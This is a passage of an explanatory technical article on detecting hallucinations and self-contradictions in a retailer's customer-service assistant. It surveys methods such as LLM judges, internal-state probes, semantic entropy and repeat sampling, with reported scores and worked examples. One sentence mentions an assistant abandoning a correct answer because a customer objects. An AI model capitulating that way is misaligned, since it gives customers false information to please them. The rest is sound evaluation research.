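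A group at ETH Zurich reported a much higher figure in 2023, finding self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote when asked for encyclopedia-style descriptions of people and other subjects. The group also used ChatGPT to detect the contradictions, with an F1 of about 80%. Each contradiction was between a sentence in the description and a second sentence that ChatGPT wrote for the same position, given the text up to that point, so a reader of the description would have seen only one of the two. In one example, the two sentences gave different birth years for the computer scientist William T. Freeman, and both were wrong.

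The 17.7% therefore measures how often a second generation produced a contradiction, which makes this an active check. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description. A passive check looks for contradictions between different positions in a text, which the group left to future work.

### Across the turns of a conversation

In a conversation, the program can look for contradictions by comparing each new claim with a list of earlier ones. Lewis and colleagues' system checks each reply's claims against this list and the retrieved document. It then adds the claims it could verify to the list, along with opinions and personal statements. They tested it on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction between two turns. With GPT-5 as the checker, the system found only 15% of the contradictions and had an F1 of 24.9 out of 100.

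The rewritten claims had lost too much context. In one claim, a speaker's brother lived out of town, and in another he lived in the city. Both could be true if there were two brothers, but the conversation made clear that there was only one. When GPT-5 also received the full dialogue, its F1 rose to 86.1. With a plain judge prompt and no splitting, it scored 89.1. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B did better with both the claims and the dialogue than with the plain prompt. With a strong judge and short conversations, the retailer may not need to split anything.

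A program that keeps a list of claims should include the unsupported ones, which Lewis and colleagues' system leaves out. If the assistant invents free return postage in its first reply and gives the correct charge in its fourth, the program can detect the contradiction only if the invented claim is on the list.

These scores come from a test in which half the dialogues contained a contradiction. GPT-5 with the plain prompt found 87% of the contradictory dialogues and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. If 25 of the retailer's 2,500 daily conversations contained a contradiction, the same judge would find about 22 of them and wrongly flag 198 others, so only one flag in ten would be right. The rate of such contradictions in customer service is unknown, but they were rare in the dialogues that Lewis and colleagues annotated by hand. Only 8 of 888 claims contradicted the document or an earlier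 fact, even though the team had deliberately included 20 conversations that seemed to contain a contradiction.

Customers can also cause an answer to change. If a customer first says that the order arrived in May and then corrects this to March, the assistant should change its answer about the refund. *SKG-Eval* (2026) separates revisions that the user has authorised from inconsistencies of the model, but it was tested for this on only six constructed conversations, too few to show how well the distinction works in practice. The retailer would also have to separate new information from mere insistence, because an assistant that drops a correct answer when the customer objects has contradicted itself and given a false answer.

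### Across the log of many users

Before comparing different customers' answers, the program has to find questions that mean the same thing and were asked by customers under the same rules. It usually does this with an embedding model, which turns questions with similar meanings into similar vectors. The vectors can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

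In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) estimated how often questions recur in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They stored half of each collection and searched it with the questions from the other half. In LMSYS, 68% of the questions had a stored match with similarity above 0.8, compared with 40% in WildChat. A shop's customers ask about fewer topics than the users of a general chatbot, so the retailer's share of matched questions may be higher.

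But similar questions don't always have the same answer. Cheema and colleagues also tested matching on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, about 10% of the matches were wrong. At 0.97, 3% were wrong, but the system found only a fifth of the true duplicates. A cache needs the high threshold because a wrong match sends a customer the wrong answer. A contradiction search can use a lower one if the judge sees both questions and can reject a pair such as "Do I pay for delivery?" and "Do I pay for return postage?"

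The retailer should not reuse a cache's groups unchanged. Cui and colleagues' cache adds a question to an existing group when a new answer from the model confirms the stored one, and otherwise starts a new group. Two contradictory answers to the same question would therefore be in different groups, and a search within groups would never compare them.

Related but different questions can also expose errors. If the assistant tells one customer that joining the loyalty scheme extends the return period and another that leaving the scheme extends it, at least one answer is false. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) collects questions about the same paragraph that differ by at most two words and checks the answers as a set. A model can pass this check even if every answer is wrong, as long as the answers don't contradict each other.

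The closest tested parallel to searching a log is searching Wikipedia, a large collection of texts by many authors in which a contradiction can be anywhere. Semnani and colleagues built an agent, CLAIRE, that takes one fact, searches for related passages and judges whether any of them contradicts it. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, which is a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed others. On a separate test set of facts that a filter had already marked as suspicious, its AUROC was 0.75.

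CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. In a study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual search tools. The retailer could similarly search its logs for possible contradictions and pass them to a reviewer who knows the returns policy.

### How often repetition exposes an error

Even a perfect comparison finds an error only if the answers differ. Suppose that the assistant answers a certain question wrongly with probability p, that the wrong answer is always the same, and that k customers ask the question independently. All k answers are wrong with probability p^k and all are right with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case, at least two answers disagree, so the chance of a contradiction is

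1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer to a question has an independent 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is 32% for two answers and 67% for five. That chance is zero if only one customer asks. It is also zero for a self-consistent error, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time (p = 1), however many customers ask. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that every detector tested did much worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that vary.

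The 32% is the chance that two answers to the question disagree, before we know whether either is wrong. If one customer has received a wrong answer, there is an 80% chance that the other answer contradicts it. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a good way to catch occasional errors, as long as somebody else asks it.

The average error rate isn't enough to predict how many contradictions the retailer will find. If every question has a 3% chance of a wrong answer each time it is asked, and 20 customers ask each question, 46% of the questions will get conflicting answers. If the assistant instead answers 3% of the questions wrongly every time and the rest correctly, the average error rate is the same but there are no contradictions.

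The formula can underestimate how often answers contradict each other, because wrong answers may differ from one another. If the true return limit is 30 days and the assistant answers 14 half of the time and 21 the other half, it is always wrong, yet two of its answers will disagree 50% of the time. The formula can also overestimate contradictions, because real answers are often not independent. Customers whose questions retrieve the same outdated page will probably receive the same wrong limit. An imperfect judge also misses some contradictions. If it recognises 80% of them, the chance of finding one between two answers falls from 32% to about 26%.

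No published study seems to have tested this prediction by collecting questions that different users happened to repeat in a real log and counting the contradictions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) comes close, but it created the repeats itself, by sending each of 270 security and privacy prompts from real users to five models ten times. By its measure, the share of prompts with consistent answers ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4, with GPT 5.5 at 97.0%.

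That measure is lenient because it counts a prompt as consistent if the average entailment score between pairs of its ten answers exceeds 0.5. Suppose that seven answers recommend one thing and three recommend the opposite, and that agreeing pairs score 1 and conflicting pairs score 0. Then 24 of the 45 pairs agree, the average is 0.53, and the prompt counts as consistent, even though the retailer would want to know about all three conflicting answers.

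### Differences that are not contradictions

Many of the pairs that a detector reports will be harmless. Some are paraphrases, such as "two weeks" and "14 days", and in others one answer mentions a detail that the other omits. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) addresses this with a judge prompt for customer service that compares two replies to the same customer on four dimensions. The prompt asks for differences in substance and accepts differences in expression.

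Hedges are harder to handle. "Delivery usually takes three days" and "delivery can take five days" are compatible, but a program that shortens them to "takes three days" and "takes five days" creates a conflict. The rewriting step must therefore keep words such as "usually", "up to" and "if", as well as the source of each statement. CLAIRE sometimes treated two people's opposing beliefs as a contradiction, and a retailer's program could make the same mistake with "you said the parcel arrived on Monday" and "the courier recorded Tuesday".

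A system can miss that two claims are about different things when those things share a name. Semnani and colleagues found that all the systems they tested frequently confused entities with the same name. The retailer would have the same problem with two kettle models sold under one product name, and adding the product number to each claim would prevent it. On Wikipedia, claims that had lost their dates also caused false alarms.

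If the program ignored small differences between numbers to allow for rounding, it would also miss real contradictions. Of those that Semnani and colleagues collected, 23% were numerical differences of just one unit. The retailer could allow "almost two litres" for a kettle of 1.7 litres and still treat return limits of 14 and 15 days as a contradiction.

An open correction is not a contradiction under the definition in *Beyond Correctness*. If the assistant writes "Sorry, the limit is 14 days, not 30", it has withdrawn the first claim. But at least one of the two limits is false, and the correction may be false. A retailer that wants to count hallucinations should record open corrections separately and check both claims against the returns page.

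## Scoring a single answer with a separate model

If only one customer asks whether a certain steam iron works on 110 volts, the log contains no second answer to compare with the first. But the retailer can run the question and answer through a model of its own and turn the output into a score. This check is passive because it sends nothing to the target model, and it usually takes one model call per answer.

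### Judging from the question and answer alone

The blind judge needs the least preparation and requires no training data. *From Tokens to Semantics* prints the full prompt for one, written for GPT-4.1. The retailer would insert the question and answer, then flag the answer if the returned probability of hallucination exceeds a threshold. If the prompt, question and answer total 500 tokens and the judge's explanation is 100, each verdict costs 0.8 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, or $80 a day for all 10,000 answers, plus any thinking tokens.

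The paper lists this prompt among its tools for labelling answers but gives no detection score for it. In 2024, *LLM-Check*, by Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, reported an AUROC of 0.503, about the same as guessing, when Llama-2-7B estimated whether answers were true without any reference material. Llama-2-7B was small even then. A current judge model has far more general knowledge and should do much better on questions such as the voltage of a well-known iron.

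To check answers about the retailer's own rules, though, the judge needs the relevant page in its prompt. More general knowledge won't help, because "You have 30 days to return it" is plausible whether the limit is 30 days or 14, and no judge can have learned this month's returns page in training.

### A judge that also receives the documents

When the prompt includes the page, the model judges whether the page supports the answer. This should be easier, but a poorly chosen prompt can still ruin the result. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested this on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers by six language models in which annotators marked everything the source text did not support. They gave four open models the source, the question and the answer, asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

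The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. The lowest, from Llama 3.1 8B, is worse than guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.582, which is still poor. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, almost never answered "Yes", so a threshold of 0.5 missed most of the hallucinations.

Rathmayr and colleagues wrote a single prompt, did not adapt it to any of the models, and call their judge figures a lower bound. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) got better results from small judges. It tested nine models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with four prompts, some with eight labelled examples, and used training data to choose the best prompt for each model. The best judge, Qwen3.5-9B, had AUROCs of 0.909, 0.859 and 0.786 on three datasets. The models and data differ between the two studies, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the retailer should compare several prompts on its own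 labelled answers before relying on any judge.

### Reading a small model's internal states

A judge reduces everything it has computed about an answer to one word or number. If the retailer runs an open model on its own hardware, it can instead read that model's internal states as the model processes the answer. This reading model generates no text. The method requires white-box access to the reading model but no access to the target model, which can be behind a closed API.

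LLM-Check was an early method of this kind, and it requires no training. A language model processes each token by distributing attention, with weights that add up to 1, over that token and the ones before it. If a_jj is the weight that token j gives to itself, the method computes

(1/m) · Σ_j log a_jj

over all m tokens for each of the attention heads in a layer, and then combines the heads. For two tokens with weights of 0.5 and 0.125, the result is −1.39, the logarithm of their geometric mean, 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The hope is that the weights differ when a text departs from what the reader learned in training.

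The attention score from Llama-2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.723 on the same answers where asking the model had given 0.503. Computing the score for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per answer. But the 0.723 comes from layer 21, and Sriramanan and colleagues report that performance varies widely between layers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the score detected only 15% of hallucinated answers. On the retailer's traffic, it would flag 530 answers, of which 45 would be hallucinated. On RAGTruth summaries written by models other than the reader model, the AUROC was 0.583.

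Later methods improve on this by learning from labelled answers. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, feed the source document, question and answer to a reader model of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and calculate 18 kinds of features. The most important is how much each attention head attends to the source while the model processes the answer. Others include the answer's length, its word overlap with the source and the score of an existing hallucination detector. A combination of four standard classifiers then turns the features into a probability.

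They trained one version on 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets and another on 10,563 answers from RAGTruth. On RAGTruth's test answers, the version trained on the smaller set did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 compared with 0.80 to 0.82. The size of the reader mattered little, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model was within about 0.01 of the best.

A Grounding Probe is simpler. The reader processes the source, question and answer in a single pass. The program takes the numerical vectors at one middle layer for the answer's tokens only and averages them. It then standardises the average, reduces it to 512 numbers x, and computes

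P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

where training has set the weights w and the constant b. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers, which took less than an hour for each reader. The four models they had used as judges now reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The part of this gain that comes from reading internal states rather than from avoiding a bad prompt is unclear, because they did not compare the probes with a well-tuned judge.

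They also combined the probe with LettuceDetect, a trained classifier that marks unsupported passages. The combined score is 0.45 times LettuceDetect's score plus 0.55 times the probe's. LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864, and the combination with the largest reader reached 0.924.

The readers took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics processor, so checking the retailer's daily traffic would take between 10 and 33 minutes. Running the reader at a different numerical precision than in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The program also shortens inputs to 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the answer is, so a retailer that attaches long documents could lose part of the answer it wants to check.

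### Following an answer through embedding space

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* scores an answer without using the documents or the question. An embedding model converts each token of the answer into a vector, so the answer becomes a path through a high-dimensional space. The method reduces each vector to 500 numbers, then appends powers and products of the most important ones, up to fourth order. The result is the vector z_k for token k.

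From labelled answers, it then fits two matrices that predict the next point on the path. A_c is fitted to factual answers and A_h to hallucinated ones, both in the form z_{k+1} ≈ A·z_k. For a new answer, the program measures how far each matrix's predictions are from the actual next vectors. With errors ε_c,k and ε_h,k at each step, the score is

ΔE = √(Σ ε_h,k²) − √(Σ ε_c,k²).

Suppose an answer has two steps, with errors of 3 and 4 for the factual matrix and 6 and 8 for the hallucinated one. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gives total errors of 5 and 10. The score is 10 − 5 = 5, so the factual matrix predicts this path better. The program flags answers that score below a threshold.

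Fitting the matrices takes relatively little data, between 206 and 2,000 entries in the paper's tests. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the embedding model and some matrix arithmetic. The method works better on longer answers. With the smallest embedding model, balanced accuracy on one test rose from 80% for all answers to 93% for those with at least 150 tokens. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that pass, so guessing gives 50%.

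Balanced accuracy varied widely between datasets. On summaries from the HaluEval benchmark, it was between 80% and 99%, depending on the embedding model. On FELM, which covers subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning, it was between 64% and 68%, while a March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 67%. Each measure in the paper is reported at the threshold that gave its best value, so a threshold set in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

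### Token probabilities as a time series

If the API returns token probabilities, the retailer can also use the target model's own uncertainty. The simplest approach is to average the log probabilities over the answer, but this can hide uncertainty about a single detail. In "You have 30 days to return the kettle", the target model may assign a high probability to every word except the number.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, keep the order of the tokens. For each position, their program takes the log probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and adds five calculated features. The most useful of these is the entropy of the alternatives,

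H = −Σ q_k log q_k,

where q_k is the probability of each token that was not chosen, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. If the only alternative to "30" is "14", H is 0. If four other numbers are equally likely, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

A small neural network with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. It averages its internal states over the 15% of positions where they are strongest and outputs a probability of hallucination. The network never receives the words themselves. Training on about 60,000 labelled answers took 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

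On a collection of ten kinds of task, HALT reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers) of 0.670. The best classifier that used only summary statistics reached 0.430. A text classifier trained on the same answers reached 0.619, so the probabilities contain information that the wording lacks.

Shapiro and colleagues got those results by running existing answers, many of them written by other models, through an open Llama model and recording the probability it gave each token, rather than by using probabilities from an API. The retailer could do the same with an open model if its API returns no probabilities. The score would reflect how unlikely the answer is according to the open model, not how uncertain the target model was.

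In a smaller test, HALT scored answers that the Llama model had generated itself. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, HALT's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.65 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that draws 20 extra answers. SelfCheckGPT did better on another question-answering dataset (0.91 versus 0.65) and on news summaries (0.68 versus 0.59), so neither method can safely replace the other.

An API may also return fewer than 20 candidates. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports requesting five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and receiving only one. When Shapiro and colleagues retrained HALT with one candidate per token, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.593.

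### What each method needs

| Method | Input | Labelled training data | Cost per answer | "Zero-resource" in the loose sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | Question and answer | None | One judge call, 0.8 cents in the example | Yes |
| LLM-Check | Question and answer; documents optional | None | 0.22 seconds on a graphics processor | Yes, without documents |
| Proxy analyser | Document, question and answer | 10,563 to 72,135 examples | One pass through a small open model, plus an existing detector | Only if documents already supplied don't count |
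| Grounding Probe | Document, question and answer | 15,090 answers | 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100 | Only if documents already supplied don't count |
| Dynamical system | Answer | 206 to 2,000 entries | One pass through an embedding model | Yes |
| HALT | Token probabilities | About 60,000 answers | Very little with API probabilities; otherwise one pass through an open model | Yes |

None of these methods is strictly zero-resource, because each uses another model, even if HALT's is tiny. The usual definitions of "zero-resource" also ignore labelled answers, which may be the resource that takes the most work to obtain, because someone had to find out which of those thousands of answers were wrong, usually by comparing them with a source.

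### Truth, support or style

These scores are all called hallucination scores, but they measure different things. When the retailer cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the answer "You have 30 days to return it" becomes false. A blind judge and the dynamical-system method have no information about the change, so they have no basis for scoring the same text differently afterward. At best, their scores indicate that an answer resembles false answers in general.

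A proxy analyser, a Grounding Probe or a judge with documents can in principle tell the two cases apart, because the returns page is part of the input. These methods are designed to measure whether the input supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, so a false answer that matches an outdated page should score well.

A trained detector may not measure support either. It learns whatever separates the two groups of answers in its training data, and this may be style. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated summaries on request, while the correct ones came from an existing news dataset, so a classifier can do well by recognising ChatGPT's writing. This may explain why the dynamical-system method reached 99% on HaluEval but no more than 68% on FELM. Singh and colleagues similarly report AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval for every reader, including the smallest. They attribute this to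 swapped names being easy to detect, but a difference in style would have the same effect.

A detector could also use length as a shortcut, since a longer answer has more room for an error. On RAGTruth, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. In HALT's tests, length alone gave 0.56 and the detector 0.72. These checks rule out length as the main explanation for the detectors' performance, but not other features of style.

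The retailer can test directly whether the detector measures support. It takes 100 correct answers about return limits, leaves them unchanged and edits the limit on the attached page. A detector that measures support should give nearly all of them a higher hallucination score than before. If the scores hardly change, the detector is responding to something in the answers themselves.

### New topics and new target models

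Detectors trained on one kind of text usually do worse on another. When Singh and colleagues tested theirs on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking tasks not used in training, the AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. Depending on the reader, six to nine of the signals reversed direction, so that a value typical of hallucinated answers in training was now typical of sound ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to document length, because they had cut the sources to 1,200 characters in training, while those in the new test averaged about 3,000.

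MiniCheck, a ready-made model for checking claims against documents, had a balanced accuracy of 75% on that collection, 5 to 8 percentage points better than the proxy analysers. But its AUROC was only 0.663 on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues compared it with their probes. A detector's rank on a benchmark may depend mostly on how closely the benchmark resembles the detector's training data.

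The Grounding Probes also transferred unevenly to HaluEval. Without further training, they reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The retailer's assistant produces dialogue, which RAGTruth does not contain.

The probes seem to have less trouble with a new target model. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six answering models out of training, the AUROC on its answers changed by no more than about 0.02 on average. But all six models date from 2023, and their mistakes may be easier to recognise than those of a model from late 2026. The probe with the largest reader had an AUROC of 0.894 across all answers, but only 0.811 on GPT-4's and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's. Those two models hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, compared with 38% to 56% for the others. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was about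 0.40 for each of them, compared with 0.76 overall. The retailer's hallucination rate is even lower, at 3%, so the retailer would need a different threshold.

HALT depends much more on the model that supplies the probabilities. When a version trained on Llama's probabilities was given Qwen's, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, barely above the 0.507 of random guessing in proportion to the class sizes. Shapiro and colleagues therefore train a separate detector for each model. This is quick for an open model, because they can run labelled answers through it. A closed chat API usually returns probabilities only for text it has just generated, so the retailer would have to label its own assistant's answers. HALT's training set contained about 30,000 hallucinated answers. If the assistant produced 300 hallucinated answers a day, the retailer would have to check every answer for 100 days to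 collect as many. An update to the target model during that time could make the earlier probabilities useless.

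## Asking the same question again and measuring disagreement

Without labelled answers, the retailer can still check whether the assistant's answers agree with one another by sending the customer's request to the target model several more times. This is an active check, so every repeat costs money.

The software sends the complete request N more times, with settings that allow the answers to vary. It then groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates a score from how the answers are spread across the groups. For example, when a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle bought in the sale, six of ten new answers might give 30 days, three might give 14 and one might give 21.

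### Two ways to score the spread

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores the answer the customer received. In their tests, GPT-3 wrote each original passage at a temperature of 0 and 20 comparison passages at 1. One variant prompts a language model to judge whether each new passage supports a given sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all 20 passages. If the assistant told the kettle customer 30 days, the score is 0.4, because four of the ten new answers don't support this. If it said 21 days, the score is 0.9.

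Of the other variants, one compares the texts with an entailment model, and another uses word vectors to find the most similar sentence in each new passage. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the original and answers them from the new passages. The simplest counts how often the sentence's words occur in the new passages. The prompted variant needed a strong model for every yes-or-no comparison because small models available in 2023 could not make them reliably.

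Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and compute

SE = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. The kettle answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their terms in the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

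Semantic entropy scores the question rather than an individual answer. It is therefore 0.90 whether a customer was told 30 days or 21, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the 30-day answer 0.4 and the 21-day answer 0.9. Neither score depends on which limit is correct.

If the API returns token probabilities, the method can weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of counting the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, because it also counts differences in wording as uncertainty.

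Those models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, and they answered from memory. Farquhar and colleagues removed the reference passages because the models made too few errors when given them. The retailer's assistant receives the returns page, so the 0.790 may not apply to it.

Long answers need an extra step because they can differ without disagreeing. Asked twice about a person, a model may describe the family once and the career the next time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. To check an answer that covers both a kettle's capacity and its return limit, the retailer would have to ask about each separately, which multiplies the number of calls.

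When the answer is a single number or option, a script can compare the samples without judging their meaning. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extract the final answer from each of five samples, treat "26" and "26.00" as equal, and compute the entropy of the results, which they call answer instability. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.80 for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, about the same as for semantic entropy. That comparison shows little, because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match. Still, a script that extracts the number of days would be enough for many questions about returns.

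The AUROC of 0.963 on one type of task overstates how well the method works. In these tasks, the prompt set a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits, and the script recorded only whether each output obeyed it, so it was already checking correctness. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on arithmetic problems, where the script did not check correctness.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

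Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. The entailment check must include the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about the capital. They used GPT-3.5 for this check, after comparing its results with people's judgments.

This rule can separate answers that don't contradict each other. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method counted two meanings and wrongly predicted an error. The retailer would have the same problem if only some answers mentioned free postage.

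*From Tokens to Semantics*, by a team at the bank BNY, uses embeddings instead. The program takes the answers in the order they arrived and adds each one to the first group whose founding answer is similar enough, or starts a new group if there is none. The required cosine similarity ranges from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the dataset. Each answer needs only one embedding, so this takes less compute than running an entailment model on pairs of answers.

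However, the result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, answer B has a similarity of 0.91 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. If B comes first, all three join one group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins it but C starts a new group, and the entropy is 0.64.

A more serious weakness is that sentences with different facts can have similar embeddings. "You have 30 days to return the kettle" and "You have 14 days to return the kettle" differ only in one number, and a threshold could easily put them in the same group. The study's test on handwritten cheques suggests this happens in practice. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, the same as guessing. Von Neumann entropy, which uses the same similarities without a threshold, reached 0.774, so the answers did vary in a useful way, but the grouping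 discarded that variation. Before using a threshold, the retailer should test it on pairs of answers that differ only in a number.

Automatic measures also differ from people's judgments of similarity. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people rate pairs of answers on a six-point scale. Three small open models had written ten answers to each of 100 prompts, half from a reading-comprehension dataset and half from real chatbot users.

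The best automatic measure of similarity, based on embeddings, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking. On Llama's answers, the correlation was 0.91 for the reading-comprehension questions but only 0.70 for the real prompts. When Wu and colleagues turned the similarities into consistency scores for whole answers, the best correlation was about 0.80, and semantic entropy did worse. They conclude that current methods typically do not approximate people's perceptions very well. A correlation of 0.80 is still useful, but the drop on real prompts matters to a retailer because its customers' questions are unlike those in a research dataset. Because the participants rated overall similarity, even a score that matched their ratings perfectly might not reflect a changed return limit.

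### Errors that return every time

Better grouping of answers can't reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them.

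*Too Consistent to Detect* measures how common such self-consistent errors are. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they generated one answer at a temperature of 0 and 15 more at 0.5, and they called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

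Semantic entropy separated varying errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. The score can do worse than guessing because a repeated error has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary and score higher. The low sampling temperature probably increased the number of self-consistent errors, since some of them might have varied at a temperature of 1. But the temperature was the same for small and large models, so it doesn't explain the trend.

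Because of this trend, repeat sampling can become less useful as the assistant improves. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 300 daily hallucinations vary between samples and the other 100 repeat. If the check catches 80% of the varying ones, it catches 160 of the 300, a recall of 53%. If a better model reduces the varying hallucinations to 50 but leaves the 100 repeated ones, the check catches 40 of 150 at the same 80% rate, a recall of 27%.

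Reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also prevents some errors, so it may still be the better choice for the assistant, but the remaining errors are harder to detect by asking again.

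Estimates of the share of errors that repeat vary widely, partly because researchers count them differently. In Arana and colleagues' tests, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times in 40 of 101 errors. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) used only three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of them matched. By this count, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. In one case, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked about an athlete who plays football.

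The count also depends on the rule for "the same meaning". For one model's trivia answers, Darshan and colleagues' share of repeated errors fell from 77% to 44% when they required matching answers to entail each other instead of sharing enough words. With the shared-words rule, disagreement between samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. They note that this gap is partly circular, because agreement both defined the groups and produced the score. When they used other measures of variation to score the answers, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but appeared in every test.

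*From Tokens to Semantics*, which covers seven datasets and four models, reports the highest figures. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial news. Standard semantic entropy is 0 whenever all samples fall into one group, so if the retailer's errors followed the same pattern, between 117 and 297 of its 300 daily hallucinations would get the lowest possible score.

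The 99% probably overstates how often a model repeats exactly the same error. The financial texts contain similar names and nearby figures, and two summaries that differ in one figure can easily pass a similarity threshold of 0.90. But a retailer that uses this kind of grouping would get the same score whether the model repeated one error or made several similar ones.

The errors that escape detection can also do more harm. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that come from uncertainty from persistent ones, which spread the same misinformation each time. For example, every customer who asks about coats would get the same outdated limit.

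Low disagreement is a poor reason to choose one model over another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures consistency across related medical prompts. Among models with similar benchmark knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts caused mistakes.

The errors that a model repeats often differ from those of other models, so asking a second model can expose some of them. If the API returns token probabilities, the retailer can also use them to look for uncertainty in the answers it has already paid for.

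### Adding token probabilities

Ten answers can all say "14 days" even though the number was a close choice each time. TopK, one of the methods in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tries to pick this up with the score

U = (1/N) Σ H_i + Var(ℓ_i).

Here H_i is the average entropy over the candidate tokens in answer i, and ℓ_i is the average log probability of the tokens the model chose. The score rises when probability is spread across several candidate tokens or when ℓ_i varies from answer to answer. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so H_i was zero and TopK used only the variance.

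CoCoA, an earlier method that the study also tests, multiplies the uncertainty of the original answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the new ones. If the uncertainty is 2 and the average similarity is 0.9, the dissimilarity is 0.1 and the score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If all the answers are identical, the score is 0 even if the token uncertainty was high, so CoCoA can still miss a repeated error.

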